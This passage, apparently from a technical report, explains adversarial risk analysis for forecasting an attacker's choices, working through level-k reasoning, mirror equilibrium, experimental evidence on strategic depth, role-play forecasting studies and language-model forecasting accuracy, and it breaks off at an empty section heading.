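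Let *p* be the defender's probability that the attacker will choose site 1. Guarding site 1 has an expected loss of 2(1 − *p*), and guarding site 2 has an expected loss of 3*p*. The defender should therefore guard site 1 if *p* is above 0.4.

Let *q* be the attacker's probability that the defender will guard site 1. Attacking site 1 is worth 3(1 − *q*) to the attacker, and attacking site 2 is worth 2*q*. The attacker will therefore choose site 1 if *q* is below 0.6.

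To find *p*, the defender has to judge whether *q* is below 0.6. But an attacker who thinks about the defender's problem will find *q* by judging whether *p* is above 0.4. So *p* depends on *q*, which depends on what the attacker thinks *p* is, and so on.

The same thing happens in any simultaneous problem. The attacker's expected utility for an action *a* is

$$EU_A(a) = \sum_{d} p_A(d) \sum_{s} u_A(a,s)\, p_A(s \mid d,a)$$

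In the sequential version, the attacker sees *d*, so the attacker's belief about the defence, $p_A(d)$, does not appear. In *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Shouqiang Wang (2011) quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson's argument that the difficulty of predicting an opponent who is also predicting the player would force the player to give up decision analysis and solve every player's problem at once.

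Solving both problems at once gives the Nash equilibrium, in which *p* is 0.4, *q* is 0.6 and the defender expects to lose 1.2. Harsanyi's argument for using this equilibrium depends on each side expecting the other to be rational. A defender who doubts this needs another way to stop the regress.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning ends the regress with a level-0 party, which does not think about its opponent and usually chooses at random. A level-1 party makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 party to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

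A level-1 attacker thinks that the defender is equally likely to guard either site. Site 1 is then worth 1.5 and site 2 is worth 1, so it attacks site 1. A level-2 defender expects this and guards site 1. A level-3 attacker expects that and attacks site 2. A level-4 defender therefore guards site 2, which sends a level-5 attacker back to site 1. Starting with a level-0 attacker gives the remaining entries:

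| Level | Attacker attacks | Defender guards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | either site at random | either site at random |
| 1 | site 1 | site 1 |
| 2 | site 2 | site 1 |
| 3 | site 2 | site 2 |
| 4 | site 1 | site 2 |
| 5 | site 1 | site 1 |

The pattern repeats every four levels, so reasoning through more levels never produces a final answer. The defender has to judge how many levels this attacker is likely to reason through.

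Suppose the defender gives a probability of 0.5 to a level-1 attacker, 0.3 to a level-3 attacker and 0.2 to one who chooses at random. The probability of an attack on site 1 is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Guarding site 1 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and guarding site 2 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the defender should guard site 1.

That is better than the 1.2 the defender expects in equilibrium, but it depends on the weights. An attacker who foresaw the decision would attack site 2, and the defender would lose 2. Guarding site 1 with probability 0.6 would keep the expected loss at 1.2 whatever the attacker did.

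The result also depends on the assumption about level 0. If level-1 attackers thought an unsophisticated defender would guard the more valuable site, they would attack site 2, and level-3 attackers would attack site 1. The same weights would then give site 1 a probability of 0.4, and the defender would be indifferent.

Levels do not always cycle. In an example from Banks and colleagues, Daphne is a level-2 bidder for the rare book, and her opponent Apollo is at level 1. Apollo thinks a bid of *y* dollars will win with probability proportional to $y^9$, so his best bid is 90% of what the book is worth to him. Daphne thinks the book is worth between \$140 and \$200 to him, most likely \$170, so she expects him to bid between \$126 and \$180.

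The article gives \$161.67 as Daphne's best bid when the book is worth \$175 to her. But its triangular distribution for Apollo's bid implies a best bid of about \$156, which would raise her expected profit from about \$10.30 to about \$11.50.

### Stopping where the information runs out

Rios and Rios Insua's rule is to add layers only while there is information for them, so the department in the marshals example models the two classes of terrorists to different depths. The department has no idea how the second class would analyze its decision, so it assesses their belief directly, with an average probability of 0.75 that marshals are aboard.

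The department models another layer of reasoning for the first class of terrorists, who it thinks can work through its decision. These terrorists would need to estimate how likely the department thinks an attempt is. The department does not know their estimate, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It simulates its own decision as these terrorists would see it, which gives an average for the probability they assign to marshals being aboard. It then puts a beta distribution around that average and simulates the terrorists' choice.

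The depth at which the analyst stops can change the answer. In the two-site example, a defender with no information could stop at any of three points:

| What the defender treats as unknown | Probability of an attack on site 1 |
|---|---|
| Which site the attacker will choose | 0.50 |
| The attacker's belief about the defence, *q* | 0.60 |
| The attacker's view of the defender's *p* | 0.48 |

In the second row, *q* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so it is below 0.6 with probability 0.6. In the third row, the attacker imagines a defender whose *p* could be anything and who guards site 1 whenever *p* is above 0.4, so the average value of *q* is 0.6. Following the marshals example, the defender represents its uncertainty about *q* with the distribution Be(6, 4), which has this average and puts *q* below 0.6 with probability 0.48.

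A "noninformative" distribution therefore still affects the forecast. Here all three answers are above 0.4, so the defender can guard site 1 without deciding which one is right.

Extra layers also require more assessments. Banks and colleagues count three distributions in a level-1 model of the attacker: one for its utilities, one for its beliefs about outcomes and one for its beliefs about the defence. Each further level replaces the last of these with three more. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) offers a faster way to calculate the results for simultaneous problems with one or more stages, but someone still has to make the judgements.

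### Mirror equilibrium

Banks and his co-authors also propose a method, called a mirror equilibrium, that does not cut off the regress at any level. The defender looks for two mutually consistent forecasts, one of the attack and one of the defence as the attacker would see it.

Shouqiang Wang, whose thesis Banks supervised, sets out the conditions. Let $\omega$ stand for one possible state of affairs. In that state, the attacker has payoffs $X_\omega$ and believes that the defender has payoffs $Y_\omega$. The defender looks for an attack forecast $P^*$ and defence forecasts $Q^*_\omega$ such that

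$$P^* = E\left[\text{best reply to } Q^*_\omega \text{ under } X_\omega\right] \qquad Q^*_\omega = \text{best reply to } P^* \text{ under } Y_\omega$$

where *E* is the average over the defender's probabilities for the states. The defender then sets the defence forecasts aside and chooses its best reply to $P^*$ using its real utilities. The method needs no common knowledge, because every input is the defender's own judgement.

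If the defender is certain of both sets of payoffs, the two forecasts form a Nash equilibrium for those payoffs. In the two-site example, the probability of an attack on site 1 is then 0.4. But if the defender is sure the attacker thinks the defender would lose only 1 at site 1, the forecast changes. The defender the attacker imagines is indifferent between guarding the two sites when *p* = 2(1 − *p*), so the forecast rises to 2/3. The real defender would still lose 3 at site 1, so it should guard that site, which gives an expected loss of 0.67, compared with 2 for guarding site 2.

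This forecast shares a weakness with other mixed equilibria. The attacker is indifferent between the sites, so it has no reason of its own to attack site 1 with probability 2/3 rather than, say, 0.1. The 2/3 comes only from requiring the forecasts to be consistent.

In Shouqiang Wang's example, a convoy chooses between two routes and an attacker chooses which one to mine. The three possible states have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The mirror equilibrium gives an attack on the first route a probability of 0.300. Averaging the payoffs and then finding the Nash equilibrium gives 0.302, and Harsanyi's approach gives 0.301 on average. The three methods rest on very different assumptions but produce nearly the same forecast in this example.

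The differences can be larger with three or more parties. Daphne might expect a third bidder to bid high while thinking that Apollo expects that bidder to bid low. Banks and colleagues say a mirror equilibrium can represent these differing beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Auctions Using Mirror Equilibrium and Bayes Nash Equilibrium* extends the method to bidders who are risk-averse or risk-seeking.

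### How many steps do people take?

Rosemarie Nagel (1995) studied this question with a guessing game. Each player picks a number, and whoever is closest to a given fraction of the average wins. If the range is 0 to 100 and the fraction is two-thirds, random choices average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Further reasoning leads towards the equilibrium at 0. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) reports that John Duffy and Nagel later classified 73% of first-round players as level 1 or 2 and fewer than 5% as level 3.

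Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1995) estimated from twelve two-player games that 17% of players were at level 0, with a confidence interval from 6% to 30%. The players were fourth- or fifth-year finance and accounting students, so they may have been unusually comfortable with such problems.

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy. In their model, a level-2 player expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents, not only level-1 opponents, and players at higher levels expect a mixture of all the levels below them. They suggested that the levels follow a Poisson distribution and that people take 1.5 steps on average. They offered this as an "omnibus guess", but later researchers often cited it as an established finding.

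Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, tested these models on ten earlier datasets, with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to some of the games and scored its predictions on the others. For the cognitive hierarchy, the average number of steps was almost certainly between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the earlier suggestion. (The article's introduction gives 0.51 to 0.59, which does not match its detailed results.)

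In the two-site example, the defender should guard site 1 under either average. Level-0 attackers choose at random, level-1 attackers choose site 1, and higher levels choose site 2 because they expect most defenders to guard site 1. With an average of 1.5 steps, 22% of attackers are at level 0 and 33% at level 1, so the probability of an attack on site 1 is 0.45. With an average of 0.73, it is 0.59. The decision changes only if the average is above about 1.7.

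A model by Stahl and Wilson that combines levels with errors made the best predictions of the published models that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested. Its players choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda EU}$, where *EU* is the action's expected utility to them and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. If $\lambda$ is 2, a level-1 attacker in the two-site example chooses site 1 with probability 0.73 instead of 1. This probability depends on the scale of the utilities, so doubling them all would raise it to 0.88.

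When fitted to all the data, this model put 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. The level-0 share is surprisingly high, because many researchers assume that level-0 players exist only in other players' minds. It could mean that many people do not think strategically in an unfamiliar game, or that the model counts some other kind of reasoning as random choice. A level-k model with a simpler treatment of errors could not separate random choices from mistakes, so the level-0 share could be anywhere from 1% to 42%.

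Wright and Leyton-Brown then combined the cognitive hierarchy with the same kind of errors. This model predicted better with two parameters instead of five. Nash equilibrium predicted poorly. In 82% of the games, somebody chose an action that had zero probability in every equilibrium.

Most of these games had only three actions per player, which makes high levels hard to detect. But the four games with more than five actions gave an even lower average, 0.22 steps. Few players seem to go beyond level 2 in a game they have not played before. These experiments cannot rule out that a criminal group with months to plan would go further.

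### Why choices alone do not reveal a level

Attackers at levels 1, 4 and 5 all choose site 1 in the two-site example, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their choices. Gill and Rosokha addressed this problem by recording players' beliefs as well as their choices. They had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against randomly chosen partners. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

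Before each repeated game, the students chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely other players were to choose each strategy. These stated beliefs show whether a student who always defects is at level 1, thinking that all ten strategies are equally likely, or at level 2, expecting others to defect.

| Consistent with | First game | Last game |
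|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Students moved towards level 2 with experience, and those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 than level 1. But about a third fitted neither level, even though the researchers chose the margin of error that placed the most students at exactly one level. The researchers did not test for levels above 2.

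A level measured in one setting may not apply in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between their levels in the first family and in the second. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in the first family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the second. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and direct tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict people's levels.

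An analyst who has worked out how many steps of reasoning a criminal uses when stealing data should therefore not assume the same number for extortion. The experiments are more useful for weighting the different levels of reasoning than for assigning a level to a particular opponent.

### Mixing different ways of reasoning

An opponent might not use level-k reasoning. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos, 2016) covers opponents who choose at random, seek a Nash equilibrium, use level-k reasoning, use mirroring or follow prospect theory. The analyst averages the action distributions of these opponent types, as in the earlier mixtures.

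Prospect theory describes people who judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and who give probabilities more or less weight than their actual values. Suppose an attacker thinks that the defender will guard site 1 with probability 0.65. Attacking site 2 is worth 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 and attacking site 1 is worth 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, so an attacker who maximizes expected utility will choose site 2. An attacker who treats the 0.65 as 0.5 but leaves the 0.35 unchanged will value site 2 at only 1 and choose site 1.

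A defender unsure of the attacker's method might use these weights:

| Kind of attacker | Weight | Probability of choosing site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium-seeking | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Level 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Level 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Prospect theory, as above | 0.1 | 1 |

The overall probability of an attack on site 1 is 0.58, so the defender should guard that site. The weight on the equilibrium-seeking attacker does not affect this decision, because that attacker's mixed strategy leaves the defender indifferent between the sites. Only the other kinds of attacker can make one site the better choice.

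### Learning from what the opponent does

If the defender faces the same attacker repeatedly, each attack is evidence about how the attacker reasons. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021), which concerns programs that learn to play against changing opponents, uses Bayes' rule to update the weight on each level *m* after an action *a*:

$$p(m \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid m)\, p(m)}{\sum_i p(a \mid i)\, p(i)}$$

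The earlier weights were 0.5 for level 1, 0.3 for level 3 and 0.2 for a random attacker. If the attacker then chooses site 2, the weight on level 1 falls to zero, because a level-1 attacker would never choose that site. The weight on level 3 rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the weight on the random attacker rises to 0.25. The probability that the next attack will be on site 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.125, so the defender should switch to guarding site 2.

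That is a large change to make after one attack. It happens because the model assumes that level-1 and level-3 attackers never make mistakes. If they choose the wrong site 10% of the time, the forecast moves less:

| Probability that the next attack is on site 1 | No mistakes | 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| After an attack on site 1 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| After an attack on site 2 | 0.125 | 0.29 |

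*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes a method that updates more slowly. It keeps a count for each model of the opponent and adds one when that model predicts the action correctly. Starting from counts of 5, 3 and 2, an attack on site 2 would raise the level 3 model's count to 4. If the random model's count doesn't increase, the probability of site 1 falls only to 0.55. Counting makes sense if the attacker may reason differently each time, while the Bayes calculation above assumes one attacker with a fixed method.

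Some kinds of attacker are hard to tell apart even with many observations. An equilibrium-seeking attacker chooses site 1 with probability 0.4, and one who picks sites at random chooses it with probability 0.5. Distinguishing them with a 5% chance of error either way would take more than 200 attacks.

The attacker learns from the same events. If it attacks site 2 and succeeds, it discovers that the defender was guarding site 1 and may expect the defender to move the guard. A defender who assumes the attacker is fixed at level 3 would move it, leaving site 1 open to an attacker who has thought one step further.

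## Which methods have forecast opponents' decisions best?

A defender could get very different probabilities for the same attack by asking an expert, simulating possible attackers or weighting levels of reasoning. There is little evidence on which methods have predicted real opponents' decisions. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) describes emailing 474 game theorists to ask for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts. The 18 replies contained no substantive evidence.

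### Game theorists against role-players

Green then compared three forecasting methods on six real conflicts. In one, nurses went on strike over a pay offer. In another, American football players and team owners disputed how to share revenue, and in a third, a steel company's managers disagreed about buying new plants. Participants received a written description of a conflict, usually with the names disguised, and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one actually made.

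Some participants, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists did the same, knowing that Green wanted to test game theory. The rest role-played in groups. For the nurses' dispute, two people played managers, two union negotiators and one a mediator. Most groups argued for 45 minutes to an hour, and each group's decision counted as one forecast.

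Averaged over the six conflicts, role-play forecasts were right 64% of the time, game theorists' forecasts 37%, and forecasts from unaided judgement 28%. Random guesses would have been right 27% of the time.

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from one conflict, between a drug company's board and the users of one of its drugs. In that conflict, the game theorists were right 84% of the time and the unaided participants 34%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated average accuracy without this conflict and found 28% for the game theorists, no better than random picks, and 61% for role-playing.

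Two commentaries on the study suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen for their own research: an employee's grievance over pay, a takeover battle between two telephone companies, and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Green also left out the drug company conflict, added more student forecasts, and recoded some earlier answers.

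| Conflict | Random pick | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Euphrates water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
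| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists did better on the three new conflicts than on the old ones, but over all eight they were right no more often than the students. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time. Spending longer on the task did not make their forecasts more accurate either.

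Most people would not have expected these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-playing and 30% for unaided novices.

Analysts can also use role-playing to estimate the probabilities of an opponent's actions. If six out of ten role-plays end in a strike, the analyst can give a strike a probability of 0.6, though with ten runs the standard error is about 0.15. An analyst who had done this for the eight conflicts would have given the actual decisions an average probability of 0.62. Using the shares of game theorists who chose each decision would have given an average of 0.31, and a probability of zero for the actual decision in the telephone takeover. A defender could run separate role-plays for each decision it was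 considering, but Green's results cover only the circumstances that actually arose.

Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description, and that ten forecasts from game theorists would cost about the same. Persuading managers to believe a role-play may be harder than paying for it. Green reports that executives at a New Zealand electricity company role-played the managers of competing generators, then ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs about the market. One of the company's managers later said the exercise had "already foretold the future".

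### How far to trust the comparison

Role-playing forecast decisions more accurately than the game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The average lead was 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 41 points if the conflicts are treated as a random sample. Role-playing's own accuracy is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 79% on the same assumption, because the results varied so much between conflicts. Green did not choose the conflicts at random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

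The game theorists may have made little use of game theory. Green asked five economics students to rate the game theorists' explanations of their forecasts from 0 to 10. The average was 2.6 for showing knowledge of game theory and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts whose explanations scored at least 3 for knowledge were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Ten game theorists who declined to take part wrote that game theory did not suit the problems or that they had too little information. The study measures what game theorists can do in about 40 minutes with a short description. A team that researched each side's aims and built a full model might do better.

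The multiple-choice scoring gave no credit for near misses. In the football dispute, 88% of the game theorists expected a strike but disagreed about how long it would last, so only 29% were right. Green rescored the forecasts, giving credit for those close to the actual decision. The game theorists got 2 out of a possible 12 points for the first six conflicts and role-playing got 10.5, so near misses do not explain the gap.

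Counting right answers also ignores useful warnings. Armstrong describes a negotiation, not among Green's conflicts, between a forecasting institute and its publisher over journal royalties. Role-playing gave a 42% chance that the contract would be cancelled, unaided judgement gave 12%, and the two sides did cancel it. Role-playing was wrong if its most common result counts as the forecast, but somebody who took the 42% seriously would have prepared for a cancellation. Its Brier score was also better, at 0.34 compared with 0.77 for unaided judgement.

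The forecasters were given a short list of options that they knew included the actual decision, which made the task easier than most real forecasting. A defender has to draw up the list and may leave out the attack that happens.

The results may not apply to secret attacks. All eight conflicts in the table involved parties who dealt with each other, often face to face, whereas a criminal who secretly studies a company's network does not negotiate with the company. The drug company's conflict is the closest to a secret attack, because only the company's board members appeared in the role-plays. It is also the only conflict where the game theorists did better than the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Green quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who argued that people behave more like self-interested maximizers in anonymous markets than in strategic dealings with others. One conflict is too few to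 test this idea, but it is a reason not to assume that role-playing would forecast a cyberattack best. Students may also find it easier to play a union negotiator than a member of a secretive armed group.

The evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Armstrong and colleagues had collected most of the earlier role-play and unaided forecasts for four of Green's first six conflicts. Armstrong also wrote a favourable commentary in the same journal as Green's first article. In it, Armstrong says that Green was promised publication, with the editor's permission, subject to reasonable responses to the reviewers. Armstrong also recommended that somebody who believed in game theory repeat or extend the work. Such a study would be much stronger evidence than another by the same researchers.

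### Experts, analogies and imagining the other side

*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, all made using unaided judgement. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Some novices imagined 100 similar situations and said how many would end in each decision, but this did not make them more accurate.

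Experts were no more accurate when they were confident, either. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of the high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of the low-confidence ones. With only 68 high-confidence and 35 low-confidence forecasts, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give a defender no reason to prefer the more confident expert.

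Experts did better when they followed a set procedure for comparing the conflict with earlier ones. Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes a procedure in which an expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates how similar each one is, and says which of the possible decisions its outcome corresponds to. An administrator then works out the forecast. For example, an expert on pay disputes might recall one that ended in a short strike and rate its similarity as 8 out of 10, and another that ended in a settlement and rate it as 4. The administrator could then forecast a short strike. Having an administrator work out the forecast makes it harder for the expert to choose analogies that fit a conclusion already reached.

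*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) found that 46% of experts' forecasts were right when they used structured analogies, compared with 32% when they were unaided. When experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of their forecasts were right. That is almost as accurate as role-playing, but these experts may have been forecasting the more familiar kinds of conflict. The method is least useful for rare attacks, because an expert may not be able to name even one close analogy.

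In a study of nine conflicts, acting out the parties' roles forecast decisions more accurately than following the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think about how each party would see the situation, then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, while guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones.

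One possible explanation is that a person thinking alone has to work out several rounds of each side's responses to the other, while role-players simply respond. Taking a side also changes how people see the facts. Green cites an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which people read identical material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. Those expecting to represent the complainant gave different estimates from those expecting to represent the defendant. Role-players may therefore share some of the real parties' biases, which a neutral forecaster would have to imagine.

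This is a reason for caution about adversarial risk analysis, because Ríos Insua and colleagues also describe the defender as stepping into the attacker's shoes. But Green and Armstrong's participants thought about the roles and then made a prediction without a calculation in between, so their results do not show whether calculating the attacker's choice would help.

### Recomposing a forecast from two judgements

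Gomez and colleagues tested a simple version of this calculation with 96 people in Spain in April 2019. The researchers asked whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call elections, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition.

For each question, participants first gave a direct probability. They then judged the lowest chance of success at which the person would act (*b*) and the person's actual chance of success (*c*). Finally, they gave a direct probability again. They earned more for more accurate forecasts.

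If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, *b* is the utility of not acting. The researchers used four rules to turn *b* and *c* into a forecast, which is called recomposition. In this table, the last two columns show what each rule gives for two possible pairs of answers:

| Rule | Probability of acting | *b* = 0.6, *c* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict utility maximization | 1 if *c* is above *b*, 0 if below | 1 | 0 |
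| Adversarial risk analysis | $\Phi\left((c-b)/\sigma\right)$ | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Proportional | $c/(c+b)$ | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Logit | $e^{c}/(e^{c}+e^{b})$ | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The second rule allows for error in the participant's judgements. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in *c* − *b*, set to 0.3 in the table. The researchers used larger values for participants who said they knew less about the subject. (The article's formula divides by $\sigma^2$, but it should divide by $\sigma$.)

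Strict utility maximization had a worse Brier score than the direct forecasts. The other three rules did better than the direct forecasts and scored about the same as one another. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the softer rules improve accuracy and make each forecast consistent with the participant's own judgements. About 30% of the direct forecasts were inconsistent with those judgements. For example, a participant might think that May's chance of winning was below the minimum she would accept, yet still give elections a probability above 0.5.

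However, under all four rules, about half of the recomposed forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5. In the published abstract, Gomez and colleagues call the performance "reasonable".

The article does not report how the three events turned out, but none seems to have happened. May left office that summer without calling another general election, Coca-Cola announced no cannabis drink, and Nadal played on clay that spring. If none did happen, the Brier score was the square of the forecast, so lower forecasts always scored better. Someone who answered 0 to everything would have had a perfect score without knowing anything about May, Coca-Cola or Nadal.

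The recomposed forecasts were also on the wrong side of 0.5 more often than the direct ones. About 41% of the direct forecasts were above 0.5, whereas all four rules give a probability above 0.5 whenever *c* is above *b*, which was true of about 47% of the pairs of answers. The softer rules therefore improved the average score by being less extreme when they were wrong, not by picking the right side more often.

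An invented example shows how large this effect can be for events that do not happen:

| Forecasts | Share above 0.5 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 or 0.9 | 41% | 0.34 |
| Always 0.4 or 0.6 | 47% | 0.25 |
| The first row's forecasts, moved halfway to 0.5 | 41% | 0.25 |

The second forecaster is wrong more often than the first but has a better score. The first forecaster's answers would score just as well if they were moved halfway to 0.5, which requires no judgement about the opponent. Comparing the recomposed forecasts with direct forecasts adjusted in the same way would show whether *b* and *c* added useful information.

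The logit rule gives the least extreme forecasts. Because *b* and *c* are both between 0 and 1, its result is always between 1/(1 + *e*) = 0.27 and *e*/(1 + *e*) = 0.73. Someone certain that May would win, and that May would act even with no chance of winning, would still get 0.73. These limits come from measuring *b* and *c* on a scale from 0 to 1, not from evidence about how people decide.

The researchers also averaged the recomposed forecasts of the participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions, which scored 0.194. Some of the improvement probably comes from the averaging. If two people give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to an event that does not happen, their scores are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34, but their average forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. A fair test of whether selecting consistent people helps would compare their average forecast with the average forecast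 of all participants.

Thinking about *b* and *c* may have improved direct forecasts a little. Most participants kept their first forecast afterward, but when they changed one, its Brier score improved by 0.05 on average. This suggests that an analyst could ask about *b* and *c* before asking for a direct forecast, even without using a formula. However, if none of the events happened, the improvement only means that people lowered their forecasts.

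The 96 participants gave 288 direct forecasts, but these concerned only three events, so a different three could have produced a different ranking of the rules. The participants were also not forecasting their own opponents. Nadal, for example, had no reason to hide his tournament schedule from them or change it in response to their forecasts. The experiment therefore tested predictions of strangers' decisions, without the concealment and adaptation that make an attacker hard to predict. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing their method with role-playing in future work.

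### Does decomposition reduce the variance?

Ríos Insua and colleagues argued for decomposition by claiming that it cuts the variance of the attack probabilities from about 0.056 to about 0.000022. But as explained earlier, the second figure measures only the error from using 10,000 random draws, and the rest of their comparison has the same problem.

Under their assumptions, the exact probability of an attack is 2/3 without the defence and 1/3 with it. Simulation error also explains how the two estimates vary together. An attacker who attacks a defended target would also attack an undefended one, so a third of the draws produce an attack in both cases. The covariance should therefore be

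$$\frac{1/3 - (2/3)(1/3)}{10{,}000} = 0.000011$$

which matches the reported figure.

The article also concludes that direct answers would have to fall between 0.49 and 0.51 to be as precise as the calculated ones. With 100 draws per estimate instead of 10,000, the same reasoning would give a range of 0.4 to 0.6, even though nobody's knowledge of the attacker would have changed.

The 0.056 instead measures how widely experts' direct answers would vary if they could give almost any probability. A fair comparison would use the variance of the probabilities calculated from different experts' inputs. Suppose each expert gives one number for the utility of not attacking and another for the attacker's own estimate of its chance of success, and these numbers vary as widely as the article's distributions allow. Under strict utility maximization, two-thirds of the experts would get a probability of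 1 for an attack on the undefended target, and the rest would get 0. The variance would be 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.22, about four times the figure for direct answers.

Decomposition can therefore increase disagreement between experts, depending on how they express their uncertainty. Even if it did reduce variance, the forecasts would not necessarily be more accurate, since experts who always answered 0.5 would have zero variance.

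### Language models as forecasters

An analyst could also ask a language model to predict an opponent's move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reported 21 simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the rival leaders. On each turn, each model forecast the other side's next action before choosing its own. Payne scored the actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

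| Model | Average error in points | Forecasts within 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, and Gemini 3 Flash tended to overestimate it. Some of the worst errors came near deadlines, when a model predicted continued restraint and its opponent suddenly escalated. The averages are hard to judge without knowing how well a simple rule would have done, such as predicting that the opponent would repeat its last action. The opponents were language models too, so the results may not apply to human leaders.

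Winning such a game is not evidence of good forecasting either. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured the two separately in a repeated hide-and-seek game against computer programs whose true probabilities the researchers knew. With only two actions, a forecast of 0.51 leads to the same choice as one of 0.99, so a player can do well with inaccurate probabilities. After training on examples of good play, the small model Qwen2.5-7B earned more against one of the programs. But in a separate test, the squared error of its forecasts was about two and a half times that of always answering 0.5.

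The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, a more capable model. When it had to infer from past moves what the opposing program expected it to do, its estimates were less accurate than a constant estimate of 0.5. In another test, it chose the best action 67% of the time using its own estimates of the program's beliefs, and 96% of the time when given the true ones.

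## How should one act when the distribution stays uncertain?

A defender who has used any of these methods may still have only a rough idea of what the attacker will do. This is often enough, because the same decision can be best over a wide range of probabilities.

### Break-even probabilities

In a break-even analysis, the analyst finds the attack probability at which two decisions are equally good. The defender then only has to judge whether the real probability is higher or lower.

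In the routing example, the safe route is better than going without the key if $p_1$, the probability of an attack without the key, is above 0.55. It is better than going with the key if $p_2$, the probability of an attack with the key, is above 0.79. The expected value is $-162.32\,p_1$ without the key and $-3.48 - 108.02\,p_2$ with it, so going without the key is better than going with it if $p_1$ is below $0.02 + 0.67\,p_2$, which is about 0.17 when $p_2$ is 0.23.

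The simulation by Ríos Insua and colleagues gave 0.66 for $p_1$ and 0.23 for $p_2$, which are far from these limits. A user who distrusted the simulation might say only that $p_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.9 and $p_2$ between 0.1 and 0.5. Buying the key would then give an expected utility of at least −57, and not buying it would give at most −65. The user should therefore buy the key, and narrowing the ranges would not change that decision.

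### Why one attack probability is not enough

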